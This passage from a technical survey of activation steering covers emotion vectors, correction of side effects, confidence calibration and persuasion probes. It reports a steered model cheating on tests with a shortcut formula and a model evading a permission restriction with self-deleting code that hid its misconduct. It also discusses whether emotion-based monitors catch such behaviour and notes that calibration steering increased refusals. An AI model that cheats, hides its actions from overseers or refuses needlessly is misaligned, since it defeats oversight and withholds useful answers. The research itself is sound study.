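Steering sometimes changed the model's conduct without changing its wording. When the researchers steered towards "desperate" in the cheating task, the model's reasoning stayed composed, and nothing in the transcript expressed desperation. The model noticed that the test lists were mostly evenly spaced numbers, checked ten entries of each list, and used a shortcut formula that would give wrong sums for other lists. Steering away from "calm" led to the same kind of cheating, but with capital letters and outbursts. A test that scored only the text's emotional tone would therefore have missed the effect of steering towards "desperate". More generally, steering for a harmless purpose can weaken a model's safety behaviour even when its ordinary answers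 look fine.

### Do the vectors represent emotion?

The vectors clearly affect the model's conduct, but calling them "desperate" or "calm" is an interpretation. Peiris (2026), in *Functional Emotions or Situational Contexts?*, proposes that they may reflect the situation a character is in. Stories about desperate people are usually also about people running out of options, so a vector extracted from them could represent the lack of options rather than desperation itself. Steering along it would then make the model act as if it had few options left, which could lead it to cheat without using any emotional language.

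Peiris also cites evidence from Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview. In one set of tests, vectors for positive emotions made destructive actions more common, and vectors for negative emotions made them less common. The vector for "perfectionist", a personality trait, also made them less common, as did the one for "paranoid". Peiris argues that both put the model in a situation that calls for care. In other episodes, the desperation vector became more active while the model was failing at a task and less active once it had found a way forward, even a dishonest one.

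These observations fit the situational account, but they don't rule out the emotional one. Different negative emotions affect people differently, so fear could restrain a model while desperation drives it to cheat. People are also often satisfied with wrong answers, so the emotional account could also explain why vectors for hope and satisfaction became active as the model presented an incorrect proof, which Peiris finds anomalous. The situational account is flexible too, since one can describe almost any behaviour as suited to some situation. Steering with the "calm" vector greatly reduced cheating, which counts against Peiris's suggestion that this steering may change only how the output sounds.

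Peiris proposes a test using episodes in which Mythos Preview concealed its own misconduct. In one, it got around a restriction on its permissions using code that then deleted itself. Anthropic analysed these episodes with a sparse autoencoder and found that features for concealment and strategic manipulation were active, but the system card doesn't report the activity of the emotion vectors. The test would measure both. If the emotion vectors don't change while the concealment features are active, a monitor based on emotions would miss this kind of misconduct. Peiris also suggests checking whether features for cheating become active before the desperation vector does. If they do, desperation would look like a by-product.

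The concealment test would show whether emotion vectors make an adequate monitor. It could not show whether the "desperate" vector represents an emotion or a situation when it causes cheating, because concealment may involve something else. Distinguishing the two would require stories in which the emotion doesn't match the situation, such as a calm person with no options and a desperate person with many. One could then extract one vector for the emotion and another for the situation, and steer with both.

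A direction for tone may also capture the situations in which people use that tone. People tend to speak assertively in emergencies, when giving orders, or when the evidence is overwhelming. If the assertive texts used to compute a vector come largely from emergencies, steering with it might make a model act as if there were an emergency. Computing the vector from pairs of texts that describe the same situation in different tones would reduce this risk.

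### Remedies

The simplest remedy is to mention the affected property in the prompt. Cho, Yuan and colleagues took the strongest conflict they found for each model and type of conversation, such as friendly replies becoming less professional, and tried to correct it in four ways. The first was to ask for both styles. The second was to ask for the original style while steering towards the one that had weakened, or away from one that had wrongly increased. The other two used replies produced by asking for both styles, and trained the model either to imitate them or to prefer them to uncorrected replies. The middle columns of the table give the average change in win rate, in percentage points.

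| Method | Requested style | Affected style, in the desired direction | Cases in which the side effect was reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asking for both styles | −13.5 | +28.5 | 87.5% |
| Steering | −21.9 | +19.2 | 50.0% |
| Training by imitation | −22.1 | +26.6 | 83.3% |
| Training on preferences | −26.9 | +29.8 | 50.0% |

All four methods weakened the style the user had asked for, and steering restored the least of the style that prompting had affected. The comparison wasn't designed to favour either side, but it is slightly uneven because the prompting average includes two models whose activations the researchers couldn't access. These are the study's only steering results. They show how well a vector repairs a side effect of prompting, which may differ from how well it repairs a side effect of another vector.

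Adarsh and colleagues tested that second case. They extracted a vector d for a property of discourse, such as formality, and added or subtracted it alongside the behaviour vector b:

h becomes h + αb ± k|α|d

The correction grows with the steering strength, and k sets its relative size. The correction returned the property to its original score in 78% of cases. The intended behaviour counted as surviving if the model preferred the same one of two answers as it had under the original steering, which it did in 93% of those cases.

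Both figures overstate how well the correction would work in practice. The researchers applied it only to replies where they already knew the property had moved from one end of the scale to the other. For each reply they increased k until the score recovered, and for each setting they reported the best of three versions of the method. The correction also had side effects of its own. A person read 484 corrected replies and found defects in 26% of them, most often repetition. When the researchers restored formality in Qwen3-8B, only 61% of the successful corrections kept the steered behaviour.

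A more geometrical remedy is to make the steering vector orthogonal (at right angles) to u, the direction for the property that needs protecting, by removing the vector's component along u, as ablation does with an activation. Steering then won't change the projection onto u at that layer, but its effects in later layers may still change the property. In the example of thoroughness and uncertainty disclosure, removing the component along the thoroughness direction (1, 0) from the uncertainty vector (0.6, 0.8) leaves (0, 0.8). The later layers turn this into (0, 1.6), which has a forecast effect on thoroughness of −1.6 × 0.6 = −0.96, twice the side effect of the original vector.

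Experiments also suggest that orthogonalisation does not reliably prevent side effects. Ong and colleagues cite *Do Personality Traits Interfere?* (Bhandari, Naseem and Nasim, 2026) as showing that interference between behaviours persists after orthogonalisation. Goyal and Daumé found the same for a method that separates two kinds of refusal. Adarsh and colleagues tried three versions of their correction, and the one that made the corrective vector orthogonal to the behaviour vector did no better than the other two. They also found that the behaviour and discourse vectors were already nearly orthogonal at the middle layers, where they steered, and became more aligned or opposed only in later layers. Orthogonalisation therefore had little to remove, even though steering had changed the discourse.

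It might work better to use the forecast and remove the component of v that the later layers will turn into a change in thoroughness. This component lies along Wᵀr (W with its rows and columns swapped, times the probe). In the example, removing it changes the uncertainty vector from (0.6, 0.8) to about (0.78, 0.52), which reduces the forecast effect on thoroughness to zero and keeps about 80% of the forecast effect on uncertainty disclosure. Ong and colleagues did not test this correction, and the forecast may be too inaccurate to support it, with rank correlations of 0.35–0.39.

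*STR* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2026), short for supervised transcoder replacement, changes the model instead of the vector. Each layer of a transformer contains a multilayer perceptron, which processes every token separately. A transcoder imitates it using a much larger set of features, only a few of which are active at once. The hope is that different behaviours will share fewer features than they share coordinates in the original model, so that changing one disturbs the others less.

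The researchers replace the component at one layer with a transcoder and train it together with a temporary steering vector. The training aims to make steering produce the target behaviour without changing the model's answers on a set of protected prompts, and to keep the model's behaviour the same as before when it is not being steered. They then discard the temporary vector, freeze the transcoder, and extract a new vector from its features with an ordinary steering method.

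The researchers tried to steer models' willingness to accept correction or modification without weakening their refusal of harmful requests. When steered with a vector trained only for the target behaviour, the original Gemma-3-4B complied with 42% of harmful requests, while the STR version complied with 14%. For Gemma-3-12B, the figures were 35% and 13%. These requests came from three datasets that the researchers had not used in training, so the protection extended beyond familiar prompts. Steering remained effective, and in Llama-3.1-8B the average probability of the target answer rose from 74% to 85%.

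Yu and colleagues did not measure tone, and the protection generalised only to requests of the same kind. To use STR for assertiveness, a developer would need examples of everything worth protecting, such as accuracy, completeness and willingness to correct the user. The examples would also have to cover answering at all, since steering towards uncertainty may produce extra refusals. The developer would have to anticipate each of these before training, but Ong and colleagues found 22–33 side effects for a typical vector, many of which they would probably not have listed.

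## Reducing overconfident answers

A method for reducing overconfident answers should estimate how likely each answer is to be correct and adjust the wording to match. If a developer instead steered every reply towards hedging, correct answers would sound more tentative along with wrong ones, and readers would have no better idea which to trust.

Suppose a model answers ten questions, gets six right and states 90% confidence every time. Lowering every figure to 60% would match its overall accuracy but wouldn't distinguish right answers from wrong ones. The figures would be more useful if the model stated 80% on five questions and got four of them right, and stated 40% on the other five and got two right.

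### Measuring calibration

A model is well calibrated if it is right as often as its confidence implies, for example on 70% of the answers to which it gives 70% confidence. Expected calibration error (ECE) measures how far it falls short of this. As Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026) explain in *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, one sorts the answers into groups with similar confidence and calculates

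ECE = sum over groups of (group's share of the answers) × |accuracy − average confidence|

The Brier score compares each answer's confidence, p, with the outcome, y, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

Brier score = average of (p − y)²

Lower is better for both. For the ten questions above, the results are:

| Stated confidence | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% on all ten | 0.30 | 0.33 | 0.50 |
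| 60% on all ten | 0 | 0.24 | 0.50 |
| 80% on five, 40% on five | 0 | 0.20 | 0.71 |

ECE is zero in both of the last two rows, although the 60% figures say nothing about individual answers. The Brier score does register the difference. If an answer has a probability q of being right, its expected Brier score is

(p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The first term is zero only when p = q, so stating anything other than the true probability makes the expected score worse. Statisticians call a measure with this property a proper scoring rule. No choice of p can reduce the second term, which is 0.25 for an answer with an even chance of being right.

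### A direction for verbal uncertainty

Ji and colleagues tried to adjust the wording itself. They had Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B answer general-knowledge questions from three datasets (TriviaQA, NQ-Open and PopQA) in one sentence, hedging if unsure. A larger Llama model rated how much uncertainty several answers to each question expressed. The researchers then computed a difference-in-means vector at each layer between the questions with the most and the least uncertain answers. They used the activation at the last token of the question, before the model had written anything.

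From the middle layers onwards, the two groups of questions formed separate clusters, and the directions from the three datasets had high cosine similarity. Adding the direction at every token, across roughly the upper half of the layers, made answers express more doubt, and subtracting it had the opposite effect. Greater strengths had larger effects. A direction from TriviaQA alone also worked on the other two datasets. Steering affected Qwen much less than the other models, which Ji and colleagues attribute to Qwen's longer activation vectors, since adding a vector of fixed length changes them proportionally less.

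An LLM judge both chose the examples and scored the steered answers, so the direction might track something else that the judge responds to. To check this, Ji and colleagues extracted a second direction from examples chosen for their similarity to a list of stock phrases. Steering with it had the same effect. But the list mixes hedges such as "This is just an educated guess" with refusals such as "Not a clue", so the second direction, like the first, may combine hedging and refusal.

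### Detecting errors from mismatched uncertainties

Ji and colleagues then predicted hallucinations (here, wrong answers rather than refusals) by combining verbal uncertainty with semantic entropy, which measures how much the model's sampled answers vary in meaning. A hallucination is more likely when the answers vary widely but each sounds sure.

A logistic regression on semantic entropy and verbal uncertainty had a higher AUROC than semantic entropy alone for all nine pairs of model and dataset. The improvement ranged from 0.005 for Llama on TriviaQA to 0.22 for Qwen on PopQA, where verbal uncertainty alone did as well as the regression. Compared with the better single measure for each pair, the regression's AUROC ranged from 0.002 lower to 0.045 higher.

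The scoring may also favour verbal uncertainty. Refusals count as non-hallucinations, so a measure can score higher by predicting which questions the model will refuse. Qwen refused 37% of the PopQA questions.

Computing semantic entropy requires ten extra answers per question. Ji and colleagues also trained probes to predict both uncertainties from the question alone, which allows a warning before the model starts to answer. For Llama, this lowered the AUROC from 0.80 to 0.74 on TriviaQA, from 0.66 to 0.57 on NQ-Open and from 0.76 to 0.75 on PopQA.

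### Matching the wording to the uncertainty

When the detector flags a likely hallucination, the calibration method of Ji and colleagues steers the answer with a strength of

α = normalised semantic entropy − verbal uncertainty

The method sets negative values to zero and caps α at a maximum chosen for each model. If the normalised entropy is 0.8 and the verbal uncertainty is 0.1, α is 0.7. If they are 0.2 and 0.5, the difference is negative, so α is 0. The method can therefore make an answer sound less certain, but it can't correct one that sounds too hesitant.

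The table gives percentages of all questions, averaged over the three datasets, before and after calibration. A wrong answer counts as confident if its verbal uncertainty is below a threshold. Before calibration, almost all wrong answers were confident.

| Model | Confident wrong answers | Hedged wrong answers, after | Correct answers | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 32.4 → 22.3 | 3.4 | 48.5 → 46.4 | 19.1 → 27.9 |
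| Mistral-7B | 46.9 → 29.1 | 6.3 | 45.3 → 43.4 | 7.8 → 21.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 48.1 → 34.6 | 8.5 | 35.7 → 34.9 | 16.2 → 22.1 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 29.7 → 23.5 | 3.5 | 64.1 → 62.9 | 6.1 → 10.1 |

In the smaller Llama model, calibration removed about five confident errors for every correct answer lost. The average verbal uncertainty of correct answers rose only slightly, from 0.17 to 0.20.

The aim was to make uncertain answers sound uncertain, but much of the drop in confident errors came from models refusing to answer. In the smaller Llama model, confident errors fell by 10.1 points, with hedged errors accounting for 3.4 points and refusals for 6.7. Refusals also account for most of the fall in Mistral, while hedging accounts for more than half in Qwen and the larger Llama model. A refusal prevents a confident error, but it also withholds a guess the user might have wanted to check.

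In one example, hedging turned into refusal as steering got stronger. Llama correctly answered the Harlem River when asked which river bounds Manhattan along with the Hudson and the East. At a strength of 0.70, it answered that it was not certain but still named the Harlem. At 1.4, it answered that it was unable to verify the name.

Some of the lost correct answers come from errors in the uncertainty estimate. Llama consistently and correctly named Auroras Encore as the winner of the 2013 Grand National, but its sampled answers gave different jockeys and finishing times. The grouping treated them as different answers, so the semantic entropy was high, at 1.83. After calibration, the model declined to name the winner, saying it lacked real-time data. The estimate can also be too low when a model is consistently wrong. When asked to divide a third by a half, Llama repeatedly divided 3 by 0.5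 and got 6, so the entropy was zero and the method would not have changed the answer.

An LLM judge also decided which answers were correct. Such judges can mark down hedged answers, so the true loss of correct answers may be smaller than the table shows.

### How much the direction contributes

Ji and colleagues repeated the calibration on the smaller Llama model, adding random vectors to the same answers at the same strengths. They also tried the original direction with uncertainties predicted by probes. The table gives the percentage of confident wrong answers.

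| Dataset | Before | Random vector | Verbal uncertainty direction | Same direction, predicted uncertainties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 23.3 | 20.1 | 19.0 | 22.3 |
| NQ-Open | 40.2 | 35.2 | 26.2 | 28.5 |
| PopQA | 33.7 | 28.8 | 21.6 | 29.7 |

On TriviaQA, random vectors produced about three-quarters of the reduction, perhaps because disturbing an answer the model is unsure of is enough to change it. On the other two datasets, they produced less than half, so the direction clearly matters there. The direction from TriviaQA did almost as well on these datasets as the original one, with confident errors at 26.2% and 22.4%.

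Choosing the right answers to steer matters too. The method avoids sampling when it uses predicted uncertainties, but on TriviaQA and PopQA this version did slightly worse than random vectors guided by the sampled uncertainties.

All of these tests used short factual answers, and none compared steering with an instruction to hedge when unsure. That comparison is important because instructions did well against steering in SteerScope.

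### Separate directions for accuracy and stated confidence

Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, worked on stated confidence instead of wording. They used the base versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B, which have no training as assistants. In one prompt, they asked the model to solve a problem. In another, they asked it to rate, without attempting the problem, how confident it was from 0 to 100 that it could solve it. In a combined prompt, they asked for both.

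To measure accuracy, they had each model attempt each question 50 times. They then trained a ridge regression probe to predict the fraction of correct answers from the last token of the solving prompt, before the model began any attempt. They trained a similar probe to predict stated confidence. On test questions in Qwen, the best accuracy probe explained 55% of the variance and the best confidence probe explained 85%.

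The weights of the accuracy and confidence probes had a cosine similarity below 0.04 at every layer. Low similarity is only weak evidence that the two kinds of information are separate, but Miao and Ungar also tested whether removing one damaged the other. After they removed the ten directions that best predicted accuracy, a confidence probe kept 96–99% of its explained variance. After they removed the ten best confidence directions, an accuracy probe kept 72–96%. The two kinds of information are therefore largely separate, which would explain how a model can contain a good estimate of its accuracy and still state a poor one.

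The results from differences in means depended on the prompt. Miao and Ungar subtracted the average activation for low stated confidence from the average for high stated confidence, did the same for accuracy, and compared the two vectors. Their cosine similarity reached +0.26 at layer 21 with the confidence-only prompt, but with the combined prompt it was negative throughout and reached −0.63 at layer 15. Under the combined prompt, high stated confidence tended to go with activations typical of questions the model gets wrong. Steering confidence under that prompt also reduced accuracy.

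Miao and Ungar call the reversal "reasoning contamination" and suggest that solving a problem interferes with judging the chances of solving it. But their combined prompt asks for the rating before the solution, so the model has not worked through the problem when it gives the rating. The experiment shows that adding an instruction to solve the problem changes the activations, but it does not show that reasoning changes them.

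Another study suggests that models rate their confidence more accurately after working through a problem. In *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models*, Kale (2026) had seven models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, state their confidence before and after answering. In nearly all settings, the later ratings were better calibrated and better at separating right answers from wrong ones. The improvements were generally modest, and largest in mathematics.

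### Steering each rating to a target

To build their steering vector, Miao and Ungar used the confidence-only prompt with 11 variations, most of which added a note encouraging caution or self-assurance. For each question, they took the average activation when the model gave a rating above 75 and subtracted the average when it gave one below 25. They then averaged these differences over all questions. Comparing responses to the same question controls for difficulty and topic, though the vector may partly encode the instruction to be cautious.

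They scaled the vector to the average length of an activation, so a strength of 0.5 adds a vector half as long as a typical activation. Llama's average rating on MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems, rose steadily with steering strength:

| Strength | −0.75 | −0.50 | −0.25 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average stated confidence (%) | 18.2 | 29.3 | 37.4 | 45.3 | 55.1 | 71.4 | 85.8 |

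A vector extracted only from MATH also worked on other datasets, but better in some models than in others. Over the same range of strengths, it moved the average rating on TriviaQA from 6% to 77% in Llama but only from 53% to 64% in Qwen. Vectors from the base models also changed the ratings of the versions trained as assistants.

These curves allow a different strength for each question. The target is the accuracy probe's prediction, adjusted to match observed accuracy on a validation set. The method then looks up the strength that produces this target on average.

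For example, suppose the probe predicts that Llama has a 33% chance of solving a MATH problem. The target lies between the average ratings at −0.50 and −0.25, which are 29.3 and 37.4. By linear interpolation, the strength should be

−0.50 + 0.25 × (33 − 29.3) ÷ (37.4 − 29.3) ≈ −0.39

Miao and Ungar used a finer grid of strengths, from −2 to 2 in steps of 0.1, and a smooth curve instead of straight lines. Their method can raise confidence as well as lower it, unlike that of Ji and colleagues. But the curve describes an average question, so a strength of −0.39 may give a very different rating on a problem that Llama would otherwise have rated at 80.

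They tested the method on MATH, with these results:

| Model | ECE, unsteered | ECE, steered | Brier score, unsteered | Brier score, steered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.149 | 0.037 | 0.084 | 0.024 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.351 | 0.033 | 0.159 | 0.021 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.360 | 0.107 | 0.167 | 0.035 |

Miao and Ungar say that steering reduced expected calibration error (ECE) by a factor of 4 to 7, but by their figures it fell by a factor of 4.0 for Llama, 10.6 for Mistral and 3.4 for Qwen. The steered ratings also had a lower ECE than SteerConf, which combines ratings from cautious and confident prompts and had an ECE between 0.195 and 0.463.

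The scores are less impressive than they look, because they compare the average of 50 ratings with the accuracy of 50 attempts. A user normally sees one rating of one answer. If single ratings have a mean m and a variance s², and the model is right with probability q, the expected Brier score for a single rating and answer is

(m − q)² + s² + q(1 − q)

provided that the rating and the answer vary independently. The scores in the table contain only the first term. Suppose a model solves a problem half the time and its rating is equally likely to be 0 or 100. Its average rating of 50 matches its accuracy, so it gets a perfect score of 0 on this test. A user who relied on single ratings would find a Brier score of 0.5, twice that of someone who always said 50%. Miao and Ungar do not report how much the steered ratings of a question varied.

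The model also gives its rating in a separate pass, without solving the problem. The steering therefore cannot affect the solution, but this also leaves the solution's tone unchanged. The model could still write "The answer is clearly 12" beside a steered rating of 33%. Because the separate pass contains no answer, the model cannot base its rating on the evaluation that Kumaran and colleagues found stored just after a model's answer.

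### Intervening only on likely errors

A confidence rating given after the answer can use that evaluation. In *Calibrating Overconfidence Without Sacrificing Confidence*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had models solve mathematics problems and then fill in a confidence field with "yes" or "no". Qwen3-4B answered "yes" 97.5% of the time.

The researchers trained a probe on the text between the answer and this field to distinguish confident wrong answers from confident right ones. When the probe gives an error a probability s of at least 0.5, the method rescales the outputs of attention heads, the units that carry out attention within a layer:

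z becomes (1 + (g − 1)s)z

Here z is a head's output and g is a number learned for that head. If g is 0.2 and s is 0.8, the output shrinks to 36% of its original size. Below the threshold, nothing changes. Because the intervention comes after the answer, it cannot alter the answer.

In Qwen, the intervention changed 82.2% of the unwarranted "yes" ratings to "no", along with 10.8% of the warranted ones. Expected calibration error (ECE) fell from 0.219 to 0.117, and AUROC for separating right answers from wrong ones rose from 0.67 to 0.90. Intervening at five earlier tokens changed fewer ratings, 63.3% of the unwarranted and 5.1% of the warranted, with an ECE of 0.092. The method was less effective in Gemma3-4B, where it corrected 52.5% of the unwarranted ratings but also changed 11.6% of the warranted ones.

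Ordinary steering corrected only 0.1% of the unwarranted ratings in Qwen. This is not a convincing comparison, because the steering may have been too weak. The researchers added a vector with a length of at most 8 at a single token, whereas Miao and Ungar scaled theirs to the length of the activations. Scaling is especially important in Qwen models if their activations are as long as Ji and colleagues report.

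### Why not display the probe's estimate?

Both methods use a probe to estimate whether the answer is right, then intervene to make the model report something close to that estimate. A developer could skip the intervention and show the estimate to the user. Steering is meant to reproduce the estimate, so it will usually add error. Miao and Ungar did not include their probe's estimate among the confidence scores they compared, and Li and colleagues did not test the simple rule of filling in "no" whenever their probe passes its threshold.

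Displaying the estimate works reasonably well. Sarfati and colleagues trained probes on a model that forecasts news events. On 3,020 forecasts, the probe's expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.044, compared with 0.093 for the model's stated confidence. When the model stated about 93% confidence, it was right 70% of the time. The probe and the stated confidence separated right forecasts from wrong ones equally well, with an AUROC of 0.76, so the probe's advantage was better calibration. For two general-purpose models, ECE fell from 0.287 to 0.054 and from 0.255 to 0.102.

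A probe's output is not automatically calibrated. In the same study, one type of probe separated right forecasts from wrong ones well but was persistently overconfident. The advantage also shrank on questions from new sources, where ECE was 0.064 against 0.089 for one set and 0.140 against 0.178 for another. Kale found that predictors of this kind transferred between datasets on similar tasks, but much less well between different tasks, such as from factual recall to mathematics. A developer who displays the estimate or steers towards it would need to check it on the kinds of question that users ask.

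On factual questions, Kale's probes were better calibrated after the model answered than before, with an average expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.104 compared with 0.161, but waiting for the answer takes more than twice as much computation. A predictor trained to imitate the later probe using only the question reduced ECE to 0.133.

A probe can also correct the model's own probabilities, without a separate number being displayed. Miao, Cho and Ungar (2026), in *Correctness-Optimized Residual Activation Lens (CORAL)*, train a probe to predict the gap between an answer's correctness and the probability the model gives it, then add the predicted gap to that probability. This uses the probe's estimate directly, without having to find a steering strength that produces it.

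The best reason to change an answer's wording is that people read it, and a number beside a confident-sounding answer may not undo the impression the wording gives. A single number also cannot show which of several claims is doubtful, and it may be lost when someone copies the text into an email. These arguments support methods that change the answer itself, like that of Ji and colleagues, but not steering a separate rating, since that rating is also a number and has the same limits.

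Expressing uncertainty in words has drawbacks too, since readers disagree widely about what "possible" means. A developer could show readers the number and also include it in a prompt that asks the model to match its tone to it. This prompting method would be a natural benchmark for steering, but neither Ji and colleagues nor Miao and Ungar tested it.

### Training models to express uncertainty

Training changes the model's weights so that it expresses suitable confidence without intervention at run time. Several methods build the training objective from a proper scoring rule. *ConfTuner* (2025) uses a version of the Brier score for the tokens that express confidence, and *Rewarding Doubt* uses a logarithmic rule.

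Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly*, used reinforcement learning, which makes replies with higher rewards more likely. The model answers a question and states its confidence p. Its reward is 2p − p² if the answer is right and −p² if it is wrong, which is the same as y − (p − y)², the correctness of the answer minus its Brier score. For an answer with probability q of being right, the expected reward is

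2pq − p²

This is highest at p = q, where it equals q². The model therefore gains both by stating its confidence honestly and by answering correctly more often.

After training, accuracy was 35.8%, slightly above the original 34.5%. ECE fell from 0.383 to 0.049 and the Brier score from 0.504 to 0.166. A model with this accuracy could achieve an ECE near zero by always stating 36% confidence, but its Brier score would then be 0.358 × 0.642 = 0.23. The trained model's lower Brier score shows that its confidence helps distinguish correct answers from incorrect ones. Strongly overconfident errors, those with stated confidence above 70%, fell from 88.6% of all errors to 3.9%.

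Reinforcement learning can only reward what the model already produces. If a model nearly always states 95% confidence, it rarely gives a rating of 40% for training to reinforce. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) therefore uses supervised examples to shape the range of ratings before reinforcement learning starts.

The supervised examples also need to cover a wide range of confidence levels. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) trained Gemma 3 4B to state a confidence based on how consistently it answered a question. The registered plan used only questions where the model's most common answer was right, and it failed because the targets varied too little. The method worked with all 2,000 questions, including 893 where the most common answer was wrong. The researchers made that change after seeing the failure,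 so it needs a fresh test.

*Making LLMs Say What They Know* (2026) describes fine-tuning models to state the confidence that a probe reads from their activations. Before this fine-tuning, the models' average stated confidence was about 95–99%, even though probes could separate right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.76–0.88 in seven of the eight models.

In models with 7–32 billion parameters, the trained ratings recovered 91–115% of the probe's ability to separate right answers from wrong ones. At 70 billion parameters, two-stage training closed 66% of the gap, measured using the probabilities of the possible confidence tokens instead of the rating the model wrote. The best calibration reported, an ECE of 0.042, also required adjusting the scores after training. Most of the signal remained on new datasets, with an AUROC of 0.76 on Natural Questions and 0.83 on PopQA.

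This method puts a probe's estimate into the model's reply, as Miao and Ungar tried to do by steering, but it needs no second pass and no steering strength chosen for each question. However, the developer must be able to train the model and must check that training has not changed anything else. Steering does not change the weights and is easy to switch off. None of these studies tested steering and training on the same models and questions, and their ECE figures come from different tasks, so they do not show which works better.

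Probes can remain useful after a model has been trained to state its confidence more accurately. Sarfati and colleagues gave Qwen3-8B this kind of training, then tested it on unfamiliar mathematics problems. A probe still separated right answers from wrong ones better than the best alternative (AUROC of 0.93 compared with 0.87). But the model's stated confidence, after recalibration, had a slightly lower ECE than the probe (0.125 compared with 0.143).

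Most of these methods train a confidence score, and the prose beside it may stay as assertive as before. Guo and colleagues came closer to changing the text by training a model to insert a marker of uncertainty while it reasons. The reward was 5 for a right answer without the marker, 3.5 for a right answer with it, 0 for a wrong answer with it and −2 for a wrong answer without it. If the model has a probability q of being right, its average reward is 3.5q with the marker and 7q − 2 without it, so using the marker gives a higher average reward when q is below about 57%.

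After training, 58.7% of wrong answers came with a marker, up from 38.0%, but the other 41% still carried no warning. Accuracy across six datasets rose from 17.7% to 28.5%, though part of this gain may reflect better formatting, since the share of replies with a proper answer line rose from 58.9% to 99.9%. The marker shows where in the reasoning the model is unsure, which a single rating cannot do. The study did not test whether the surrounding sentences sounded less certain to readers.

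## Detecting and reducing persuasive and manipulative output

An overconfident answer misleads by sounding surer than it should. A reply can also change what a reader believes through the evidence it selects, the feelings it appeals to or a weakness it exploits, and none of these requires a confident tone. The argument for monitoring such output with a probe has four premises:

1. Persuasive text has recognisable features.
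2. Language models represent those features in their activations.
3. A probe can read them.
4. Flagging text with those features catches manipulation.

Even a probe that detected persuasion perfectly would detect manipulation only if persuasive text were usually manipulative and manipulative text usually persuasive.

### What makes AI text persuasive

The best evidence on persuasion comes from experiments that measure people's opinions before and after a conversation. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 UK adults discuss a political issue with one of 19 language models, which argued for a set position. Participants rated their agreement with that position from 0 to 100, and the persuasive effect is the difference between their ratings and those of a control group that had no such conversation.

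One of their experiments directly supports the first premise. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 56,283 conversations to predict, from the dialogue so far, how much a participant's opinion would change. At each turn, other models wrote at least 12 candidate replies, and participants saw the one predicted to change their opinion most. This raised the persuasive effect of two Llama models by 2.3 points on average, so a model can detect from the text alone some of what makes a reply persuasive. The gain for commercial models was only 0.6 points, perhaps because their candidate replies differed less from one another.

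The amount of information seems to matter most. The researchers randomly gave the models one of eight instructions. Telling them to use facts and evidence moved opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for "Be as persuasive as you can". Some psychological techniques, such as framing the issue in terms of the listener's moral values, did worse than that basic instruction. Tailoring the argument to the individual added less than a point. Across all conditions, the number of fact-checkable claims explained 44% of the variation in persuasive effect.

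Claims did not have to be true to persuade. When told to use facts, one version of GPT-4o made accurate claims 62% of the time, compared with 78% under other instructions. Falsehood doesn't seem to have caused the persuasion, since telling a Llama model to invent information did not make it more persuasive.

### How much is tone?

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared language models with elite competitive debaters arguing for the same positions in text chats. Some debaters returned for a second study after coaching in which they could practise against the AI. That study also limited the AI's replies in one group of conversations to human length and speed.

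| Persuader | Words per reply | Delay (seconds) | Persuasive effect relative to unrestricted AI (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debaters | 54 | 95 | −6.0 |
| Coached debaters | 59 | 110 | −4.1 |
| Restricted AI | 55 | 92 | −4.2 |
| Unrestricted AI | 294 | under 1 | 0 |

The restriction removed the AI's entire advantage over the coached debaters. It also cut the average number of fact-checkable claims per conversation from about 37 to 12. Participants' ratings of argument strength and how much they had learned fell by about 12 points each, while their ratings of feeling understood and enjoying the conversation fell by 6–7 points.

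Emphatic language did not explain the AI's advantage. The AI used fewer boosters, fewer maximisers (extreme words such as "completely") and fewer hedges than the human persuaders, and adjusting for all three left its advantage intact. A monitor that counted emphatic words would therefore have rated the less persuasive side as more persuasive.

These results suggest that information matters more than tone in political discussion, but they don't show exactly how much tone contributes. The restriction changed length, speed and the number of claims together. When the researchers compared claims and words statistically, claims had the stronger link with persuasion, but they didn't assign the number of claims at random. Word counts are also a crude measure of tone, as Chen's interviews showed. Settling the question would take an experiment that varies a message's tone while keeping its claims the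 same.

Information may also matter less outside political argument. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues cite earlier work in which information-dense conversations were less effective at getting people to take political action. In their own fundraising experiment, an AI that gave concrete facts about what donations achieve raised more money than professional canvassers, but participants also rated it higher on emotional appeal and every other mechanism in the survey.

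### A probe for persuasion

In *How Do LLMs Persuade?*, Jaipersaud, Krueger and Lubana (2025) trained linear probes on Llama-3.2-3B's activations to predict whether a persuader succeeded, what personality the listener had, and whether the persuader appealed to logic, emotion or credibility. The appeals to logic and emotion resemble Tsujimura and Tagade's clusters of assertive text.

GPT-4o wrote the training conversations, about 100 for each class. The researchers ran them through Llama and trained the probes on its activations at layer 26. They then tested the probes on two other datasets. DailyPersuasion contains conversations between GPT-based agents, typically ten turns long. PersuasionForGood contains conversations of about 20 turns in which one person asks another to donate to charity, and its labels record whether the listener decided to donate.

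Jaipersaud and colleagues tracked the prediction through each conversation by calculating the AUROC for the text up to the end of each turn. On DailyPersuasion, the AUROC stayed low for most of the conversation and reached 1 at the second-to-last turn. On PersuasionForGood, it peaked at turns 8, 10 and 12, when listeners typically said whether they would donate. Asking Llama directly whether the persuasion had worked produced peaks at about the same turns.

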